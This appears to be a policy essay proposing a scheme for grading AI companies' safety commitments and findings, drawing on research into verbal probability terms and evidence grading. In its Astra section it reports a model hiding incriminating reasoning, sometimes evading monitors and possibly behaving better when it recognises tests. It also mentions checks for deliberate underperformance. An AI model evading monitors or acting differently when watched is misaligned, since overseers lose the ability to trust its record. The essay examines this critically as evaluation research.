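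Reviewers need checking too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which reviewers are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. She also thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If so, rating the source won't help much until the company makes claims specific enough to test.

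Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Congress wouldn't need Anthropic's permission or goodwill. It would need experts to interpret what it received, though, and some of the best-qualified people already work with the company.

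## Do people apply and understand such grades consistently?

A grade such as "very unlikely" or "low certainty" is useful only if readers understand it as its author meant it. Two people who grade the same evidence should also choose similar grades, and findings with high grades should hold up better than findings with low ones. Researchers have tested these three things in climate science, intelligence analysis and medicine, with mixed results.

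### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback because he had assumed the odds were much lower.

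Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what probability they had taken it to mean. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent drew up a table that gave a range of odds for each of five phrases, which some colleagues liked and others laughed at. NATO intelligence analysts later gave 23 officers, up to the rank of lieutenant general, a set of sentences that differed only in the phrase about probability, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers were used to reading intelligence reports and knew Kent's table. They mostly agreed about "better than even", but their interpretations of many other phrases varied enormously, and they clearly weren't using the table. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a similar result from a CIA survey,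 with general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other phrases.

### How the public reads the IPCC

The IPCC defines its probability terms in every report, so its readers ought to understand them better. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC had meant in each. Some people saw only the words, others could also look at the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each term.

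Among participants who read the sentences without numbers, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33 per cent, the same as for "unlikely". The IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean less than 10 per cent. A quarter of all participants put one "very likely" statement below 70 per cent, although the IPCC uses that term to mean more than 90 per cent.

The researchers had rewritten a few of the sentences to balance the terms, which produced confusing double negatives such as "it is unlikely that there has not been significant" warming. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain much of the misreading.

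Printing the numbers reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 per cent and lowered the median answer for "very unlikely" to 17 per cent, which is still too high.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study of almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that answers matched the official meaning 27 per cent of the time when people had a link to the table of official meanings, and 40 per cent when the numbers were in the sentence. People opened the table only about one time in eight.

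Interpretations also differ by language. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' were. In the larger study, printing the numbers made interpretations more similar across languages.

If readers of company reports make the same mistake, vague words won't always favour the company. A company may alarm people more than it meant to by calling a danger "very unlikely", and reassure them less than it meant to by calling its safeguards "very likely" to work.

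### Where to put the numbers

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, ICD 203. They showed 924 people, just over half of them Australians, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, they asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the author could have meant, and for a best estimate. They then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader says 1–15 per cent and the official range is 5–20 per cent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

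| Where people could find the official numbers | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| In a box that appeared when they pointed at the word | 40% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link ever clicked on it. So if a company defines the terms in its risk report in an appendix, some readers will not see the definitions.

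The share of best estimates inside the official range rose from 59 to 82 per cent when the range was printed in brackets in the same sentence, so nearly one in five was still outside it. Some people may have answered with their own opinion of the event instead of the authors'.

### One word on four scales

Readers who do learn a scale may learn the wrong one, because official scales disagree.

| Term | Kent | IPCC | US (ICD 203) | UK |
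|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or highly unlikely | None given | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very or highly likely | 87–99% | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |

"Unlikely" covers 0 to 33 per cent for the IPCC and 20 to 45 per cent under ICD 203. By the measure Wintle and colleagues used, the two scales overlap by about 28 per cent on average across the four terms compared. People who had seen no scale scored 32 per cent on the same measure, so a reader who applied the IPCC's scale to an intelligence report would understand it slightly less well than one who knew neither scale.

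People also interpret the same word differently depending on context. When Wintle and colleagues asked about "unlikely" by itself, the average best estimate was 22 per cent. It was 29 per cent when the word appeared in sentences from intelligence reports, and 44 per cent in an earlier survey that used sentences about climate.

Budescu recommends changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. He and his colleagues worked out new ranges from Americans' answers, then tested them on Australians' and Britons' answers. About 40 per cent of answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's.

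That is a sensible way to define everyday probabilities, but it would make the scale worse for catastrophes. People use "very unlikely" for chances of 10 or 20 per cent, so a definition based on that usage would leave no familiar phrase for 1 in 1,000. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the extremes, but readers would have to recognise them, so a number seems simpler for very small risks.

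### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can also convey the same probability but leave different impressions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people.

In one study, 481 people in the UK took "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean roughly 20 per cent. But when they had to choose a reason to complete a sentence containing one of the phrases, 97 per cent of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event wouldn't happen, compared with 20 per cent of those who read "a small possibility". When they imagined a scientist using the phrase in a discussion, 48 per cent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 per cent of those who read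 "a small possibility".

The choice of phrase can affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". However, in an experiment with 802 people, the wording made no difference to how worried they were about warming.

Decades earlier, Kent had warned that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" would probably sound more dismissive than the writer intended. When Anthropic calls hidden misalignment "very unlikely", it draws attention to the reasons to think its models are safe. The wording "there is a small probability that our models have hidden misalignment" could express the same estimate, and would lead more readers to ask what happens if they do have it.

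### Do raters agree?

Even if readers understand grades consistently, the grades are of little help if the people assigning them disagree. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes. Each person first gave an overall impression and then went through GRADE's steps. On their measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce.

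| | Students | GRADE members |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression, two raters | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| GRADE, two raters | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GRADE, three raters | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GRADE, four raters | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The experts' first impressions agreed no better than the students', so the improvement seems to come from the method and not from expertise. But everyone used GRADE after giving a first impression, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the evidence a second time. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop GRADE, which gave them an interest in a favorable result.

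Adding raters made the ratings more reliable, but agreement did not improve when Mustafa and colleagues paired people up to discuss their ratings and agree on a joint one.

Other researchers have found less agreement. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), two researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence, and their agreement was 0.56. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues tried the method on two reviews, one of 48 studies and one of 125. Agreement was poor to moderate, although the raters had experience of systematic reviews.

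Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) studied how reliably people could judge intelligence reports against the US standards for good analysis. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, single raters did poorly, and a reliable assessment took a group of three or more. The raters judged the quality of whole reports, so the study didn't test whether two analysts would choose the same confidence level for one judgement, but the result gives little reason to trust a single analyst's choice.

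The best comparison for AI companies is the study of the White House commitments, whose two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of their yes-or-no scores. Companies got a little over half of the available points, and two scorers giving out that share at random would have agreed on about 50 per cent. After correcting for chance, agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, close to what Gartlehner and colleagues got with GRADE.

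SaferAI had a second pair of people check the first pair's scores. This can catch mistakes, but someone who has already seen a score of 25 per cent is less likely to give 50. Three runs of one language model wouldn't count as three separate raters either.

### Do high grades hold up better?

Raters could agree perfectly on grades that predict nothing, so agreement alone doesn't show that the grades are useful. If GRADE works, new studies should seldom overturn findings graded as high certainty and often overturn those graded as very low.

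Gartlehner and colleagues tested this with a version of GRADE used for US government reviews. They took large bodies of evidence that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, had graded high, and treated those results as close to the truth. Then they checked how often the estimates from their 160 graded bodies of evidence stayed stable.

Surveyed experts expected at least 86 per cent of high-grade estimates to stay stable, but only 71 to 76 per cent did, depending on the definition of "stable". They expected at most a third of the lowest-grade estimates to stay stable, but 54 per cent did even by the strictest definition.

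Someone using the grades to tell an estimate that stayed stable from one that didn't would be right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The grades did better in the middle of the scale, where moderate grades matched expectations.

The design may have biased the results against the lower grades. The evidence on every topic eventually became strong, so weak early results may have been right more often than weak results usually are.

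In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues avoided that problem by following 150 Cochrane reviews covering all four grades until their authors updated them with new data. The researchers checked whether each result kept the same direction and statistical significance.

| Original certainty | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
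| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

The high grade was clearly informative, but the other three were hard to tell apart. The "very low" figure looks surprisingly good, perhaps because a small, inconclusive set of trials often remains inconclusive after one more. A stable estimate can also be wrong, because new studies may share the bias of the earlier ones.

The number of limitations behind a grade was more informative than the grade itself. Results with no serious limitations were unchanged 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for results with one kind of limitation, 68 per cent for two and 62 per cent for three. This suggests that, for a reader of an AI safety finding, the number of limitations in the evidence is more useful than whether it is graded "moderate" or "low".

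### 1,514 intelligence forecasts

Researchers can test likelihoods more directly, by checking whether the predicted events happen. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011. Each included a numerical probability, as in "It is very unlikely [1/10] that either of these countries" will launch an offensive war within six months. Experts on each subject then determined what had happened.

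The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while always saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

The forecasters' main fault was too little confidence. Events they gave a 75 per cent chance happened more often than that. Mandel and Barnes found that treating 75 per cent as 90, and 90 as certain, would have cut the average error from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. It would also turn a 10 per cent chance into zero, and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe should not be treated as zero.

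Barnes worked with the unit and had promoted its use of numbers, so he had a stake in the result. But a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), also found very good calibration and too little confidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that the researchers had translated from words into numbers.

These results are encouraging for trained analysts forecasting ordinary political events up to about a year ahead. They don't show that anyone can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 one, because a few thousand forecasts contain too few such events. Both studies also tested only likelihoods, not whether judgements made with "high confidence" turn out right more often than those made with "low confidence".

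### Rules for writing grades

The experiments support five fairly cheap rules for a company or reviewer that grades safety claims:

1. Print the numbers in the sentence every time, and put them before the word. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which "unlikely [20% chance]" led people to think of extreme outcomes. With "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the right one.
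2. Make the range as narrow as the evidence allows. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges, readers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 points to 11.
3. Have at least three people rate the evidence separately, and publish how far apart they were before they discussed it.
4. List the problems with the evidence beside the grade.
5. Write forecasts that somebody can score. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out roughly a sixth of the unit's forecasts because the analysts had used words such as "could" and "might", and about a fifth of those with numbers because the outcome was ambiguous.

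A range such as "1 to 10 per cent" shows the uncertainty in a judgement, which "very unlikely" doesn't. The usual objection to the first two rules is that numbers make a guess look like a measurement. Analysts in the Canadian unit raised this objection when Barnes introduced numbers, but he reported that they got used to the numbers and that people paid more attention to the judgements because of them.

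## What does a combined scheme look like when applied to real sentences?

A reader of a safety framework needs to rate both promises and evidence such as test results, often within one paragraph. GRADE, the IPCC's scales and the intelligence standards rate only evidence, while SaferAI's criteria rate promises but not test results.

The scheme below combines parts of these methods with the three questions for sorting sentences. It is new, and nobody has tested it. It keeps the parts that did best when researchers studied them, such as written reasons beside each grade and several raters working separately. It leaves out the Admiralty code's number for each item, because analysts tend to match it to the letter they gave the source.

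### Sort first, then grade

A rater first uses the three questions to sort the sentence. Definitions, recommendations, and permissions such as "we may" get a label but no grade. If two raters sort a sentence differently, they record both answers and grade it both ways.

| Kind | What the rater judges | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | How much it rules out | Strong, partial or weak |
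| | What enforces it | A law, publicity or nothing |
| | The author's record on similar promises | Kept, mixed, broken or untested |
| Finding | Certainty of the evidence, with reasons | High, moderate, low or very low |
| | Likelihood that the claim is true | A range of numbers, or none if the evidence is too thin |
| | The source | A to F, with a reason |
| Aspiration | Whether outsiders could measure the result | Strong, partial or weak |
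| | People and money set aside | Stated or not |
| | A report on the outcome | Promised or not |

A commitment is strong if it passes two tests. The rater must be able to describe an act that would break it, without relying on the company's judgement, and outsiders must be likely to learn of that act. A commitment that passes only one test is partial, and one that passes neither is weak. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is strong, because anybody can check whether a report came out on time.

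Some commitments take effect only once the company has found something, such as a dangerous ability in a model. For these, the rater also grades the finding and writes that grade next to the commitment.

The likelihood has to be a number because a change in a company's wording doesn't show how much the likelihood has changed. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote of its Astra model that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote that it "now believe[d]" Astra met the threshold. Two days later, it released the model and dropped the word "believe". The probability had clearly risen since August, but a reader can't tell whether it went from 20 to 80 per cent or from 60 to 99.

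### Why there is no total score

Samadi's audit, the closest existing method, scores each document out of 100. Safeguards and the risk that remains after them carry the most weight, at 18 points each, while the description of the threat and the company's governance carry 12 each. Suppose one document rates 4 out of 4 for safeguards and 1 for both threat and governance, while another rates 0 for safeguards and 4 for the other two. If their remaining ratings are the same, their totals will match, even though only the first company gave good evidence that its safeguards work.

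Samadi calls the weights approximate. A total would make even less sense here, because it would add the strength of a promise to the certainty of a test result, and nobody can say how many well-run tests make up for one promise that the company can escape.

### Nine sentences

The first two sentences below come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the third from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The next three come from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The last three are Meta's, as METR quoted them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). The Future of Life Institute has since found that Meta weakened or dropped its pledge to pause, so the seventh sentence may no longer be in force.

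| | The company's words | Kind | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI "will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months" | Commitment | Rules out: partial. Enforced by: California law. Record: untested |
| 2 | OpenAI "commits to ensuring that this FGF is state-of-the-art" (the FGF is the framework itself) | Commitment or aspiration | As a commitment: weak; California law; untested. As an aspiration: weak; resources not stated; changes reported |
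| 3 | Astra "received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol" | Finding | Certainty that Astra misbehaves less on such tasks: low at best. Likelihood: 65–85%. Source: C |
| 4 | Google releases certain models only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" | Commitment | Rules out: weak. Enforced by: unclear. Record: untested. Rests on a finding of very low certainty |
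| 5 | The risks of insider misuse "are effectively addressed by our baseline controls" | Finding | Certainty: very low. Likelihood: none given. Source: F |
| 6 | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | Aspiration | Measurable: weak. Resources: not stated. Report on the outcome: not promised |
| 7 | If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, "we will stop development" | Commitment | Rules out: weak. Enforced by: unclear. Record: pledge since weakened or dropped |
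| 8 | Thresholds depend on how far a model "would uniquely enable" an attack | Definition | None |
| 9 | "Small cells of low and moderate skill actors can consistently execute" complex laboratory work | Scenario | None |

The first sentence is precise and has some legal force. OpenAI calls this document "our Frontier AI Framework" under California's SB 53, so the state's Attorney General could act on a breach. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027, counting from the day the law took effect. But OpenAI promises to publish only material changes to the framework, so outsiders might never know if it skipped the assessment.

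That label also bears on the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. It supports the Midas Project's view that OpenAI has to comply with this document. But OpenAI has some defence, because it writes there that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it sets out none for harmful manipulation.

In the fifth sentence, Google gives background checks and access restrictions as examples of its controls, but gives no evidence that they stop insiders from misusing its models. Elsewhere in the framework it mentions penetration testing, in which experts try to break into its systems, but this is only indirect evidence about employees who already have access. The F means only that outsiders have too little evidence to judge Google's reliability.

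The sixth sentence depends on Google's own view of what is relevant, which authorities are appropriate, and whether sharing would help. In August, OpenAI stated a better aim, "to issue an alert within 30 minutes" of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. OpenAI has devoted a lot of computing power to the monitoring. Someone with access to the logs could measure how often it meets the target, but OpenAI didn't promise to publish that figure.

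The ninth sentence describes one of the scenarios that Meta checks its models against, though it reads like an alarming finding. A journalist who quoted it alone would report that small groups of amateurs can already do this work.

### A promise to be state-of-the-art

Two careful readers could sort the second sentence differently. One would call it a commitment because OpenAI writes that it "commits to ensuring" something and leaves no room for failure. The other would call it a hope, for practical purposes, because it is hard to describe what would count as a breach. If a rival published a better framework and OpenAI left its own unchanged for a year, OpenAI could reply that the rival's isn't better. OpenAI's legal department also oversees the decision about which updates the framework needs to stay state-of-the-art.

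The first reader seems to have the better argument, since an undefined standard weakens a commitment but doesn't make it an aspiration. The disagreement matters less than it first appears, because readers can hold OpenAI to very little under either interpretation.

Splitting the sentence helps more. In the second half, OpenAI promises to keep the framework up to date with its own policies and procedures. If it changes how it tests models but leaves the old description in place, it breaks that promise, and an employee could prove it.

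### Half as many flags

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This count is very probably correct, but it appears under the much broader claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. The grade in the table is for a claim between the two, that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol on tasks like these.

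If both models did the same tasks, as the wording suggests, this comparison resembles a controlled experiment and starts at high certainty. The main problem is that flags measure only what the monitor notices. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

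Suppose each model misbehaves 200 times. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's cases and 40 per cent of Astra's, Sol gets 160 flags and Astra gets 80. Astra has half as many flags but is no better behaved. If Astra still had 80 flags but the monitor caught 60 per cent of its cases, Astra would have misbehaved about 133 times, which is a third less than Sol instead of half.

OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The monitor's catch rate may have fallen much less on ordinary tasks. This is a good reason to lower the certainty for bias by one level rather than two.

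The evidence is also somewhat indirect, because Astra may have recognised the simulation as a test and behaved better than it would in real work. That takes the rating down to low. The rating could fall further, because the card's overview gives the number of tasks but not the number of flags. If Sol had 2,000 flags and Astra 1,000, chance could hardly explain the difference, but if they had 20 and 10, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of Sol's to slightly above it.

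The likelihood, 65 to 85 per cent, is higher than readers might expect from the certainty, because OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra and only a large drop in the catch rate would cancel the whole difference. The range is a judgement, and another reader could defend 50 to 80 per cent.

OpenAI gets a C as the source. It published findings about monitoring that weaken its own result. Six days after the release, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and it later corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter announcement, reports the result about flags without mentioning that Astra may recognise tests. California is also suing the company over what it told the public about its monitoring and testing.

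Evidence from an outside tester with good access can earn a higher letter grade. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of a later model before its release on 17 November. An early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with all their safeguards refused throughout. The claim "this model refuses such requests even without its filters" was false in late October and true a few weeks later, so a grade needs a date and a model version.

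### A promise that waits for a test result

The fourth sentence is in the present tense, so it could describe current practice. But Google introduces the passage by saying the process "will be applied" to models that reach certain levels of ability, so the sentence reads best as a commitment.

Google DeepMind tests a new model against its critical levels and against lower "tracked" levels, which it introduced in version 3.1 of its framework. If the model reaches a level for misuse, Google develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, adding a safety case if the level is critical. A governance body then decides whether that risk is acceptable. If the tests indicate that the model has reached no level, Google deems the risk acceptable and none of the later steps are required.

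The promise therefore protects people only if the tests detect dangerous models. A result below every level is a pass, and without details of the test it should be rated very low certainty, the same as a company's private quiz.

Google tries to allow for this by setting alert thresholds that a model should reach before it gets to a critical level. It also tries to test models with the tools people are likely to give them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Good evidence on those points could justify a higher grade for that one model.

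The promise is also weak for models that do reach a level, since Google decides what is "acceptable" and may consider what is already on the market. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if another company's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. OpenAI's clause about competitors follows similar logic, but at least requires an announcement.

The sentence also doesn't identify who decides. In its new governance section, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the update improved the framework overall but calls the governance section thin.

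The seventh sentence, from Meta, has the firmest wording of the nine but the same weakness, because the duty to stop begins only after Meta concludes that its model has reached the critical threshold and that it can't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" in the eighth sentence means that a rival's model can also keep the duty from starting.

The sentence leaves open what Meta would do if it couldn't tell. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. That is a better way to handle weak evidence, but OpenAI reports having done this and doesn't promise to do it every time.

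### Objections to grading

Grades can make a guess look like a measurement, as the 65 to 85 per cent for Astra might. Publishing the reasons and the spread between raters helps, because a critic can then dispute one step without rejecting everything. Readers also guess when there are no grades, since anyone who finishes the system card will trust Astra more or less than before, usually without knowing why. That doesn't justify grading the likelihood of very rare catastrophes. It is too uncertain, so a rater should leave it blank.

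Companies would also learn to write for the raters. Some of that would be welcome, because a company that adds a date and promises to publish the result has given readers something they can check. Impressive wording wouldn't improve the grade of a finding, because it adds no evidence. For example, Microsoft writes, in a passage that METR quotes, that its deeper assessments provide "a robust indication" of whether a model has a dangerous ability, and the word "robust" wouldn't raise the grade of that claim.

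A harder problem is that a company could earn strong grades for easy promises, such as publishing reports on time, without ever promising to stop anything. To address this, raters could choose the subjects in advance, such as when the company would halt training, and grade the company's best sentence on each. Companies would then write to score well on those subjects, but they would at least have to address the ones that matter.

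The grade for Astra also shows how the scheme can penalize a company for being open. The certainty fell partly because OpenAI disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor. If OpenAI had kept quiet, a careless rater would have given the result a better grade. The best remedy is to mark down missing information too. Samadi gives little or no credit for unreported information, and partial credit for a redaction if the company explains what it withheld and why. Under a similar rule, a rater would always ask whether the monitor works equally well on both models, and would mark down a company that didn't answer.

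But raters can only ask about problems they have thought of, and probably no outsider would have asked Anthropic about its contractors' missing filters. Somebody would have to inspect the companies to find such problems, because no rule for reading documents can reveal them.

Finally, a company can avoid bad grades by writing only sentences that can't be graded. For example, the scheme gives no grade to the phrase "procedures that xAI may utilize" in xAI's framework, because it states a permission. Raters should therefore publish how many sentences they could grade on each subject, and write "no commitment" where they found only permissions. They should treat undated promises similarly, because a company can't miss a deadline it hasn't set. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in August that "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework" without saying by when.

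These rules would stop the scheme from rewarding vagueness, but California's law may still reward it. A poor grade from outsiders is unlikely to outweigh a company's legal advice.

### A trial

The scheme needs testing before anyone relies on it. Researchers could start with 120 sentences, 40 from each of three companies, drawn at random from current frameworks and system cards by someone outside the project. The researchers would publish their plan before anyone rated the sentences.

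Twenty-four raters with no ties to the companies would then grade the sentences without discussing them. All would use the same answer sheet, but only half would get the scheme's instructions. That would avoid a weakness in the GRADE study by Mustafa and colleagues, in which all the raters used the method on their second look at the evidence.

The researchers would measure chance-corrected agreement separately for the sorting and for each grade, with 1 being perfect. If raters with the instructions agree no better than those without, the instructions aren't worth reading. If raters with the instructions score below 0.5 on the sorting, that would be a serious failure even if the other group did worse, because every later grade depends on the sorting.

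The researchers would also follow the commitments for a year, because agreement wouldn't show that the grades mean anything. Two people who hadn't seen the grades would mark each commitment as kept, broken, not triggered or impossible to tell. If the first grade works, "impossible to tell" should be rare among the strong commitments and common among the weak ones. Simply comparing how often companies keep strong and weak commitments would be misleading, because a weak commitment is hard to break and would nearly always look kept.

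The grades for enforcement and record should predict which of the remaining commitments companies keep. If companies with good records keep 90 per cent of their commitments and the others keep 60 per cent, the trial would need about 32 commitments in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 90 and 80 per cent, it would need about 200 in each group, which is probably more than three companies' documents contain, so a first trial could detect only a large difference.

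Some commitments would come due quickly, including OpenAI's first yearly assessment and its promise of stronger safeguards for models at the High level. That promise now applies to AI self-improvement because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in that category in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

People with inside access could settle some cases that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that will examine its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its rules for them cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. If OpenAI agreed, these groups could tell the researchers whether it had kept a promise without revealing confidential details. The researchers should report those answers separately, because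 readers would have to take them on trust.
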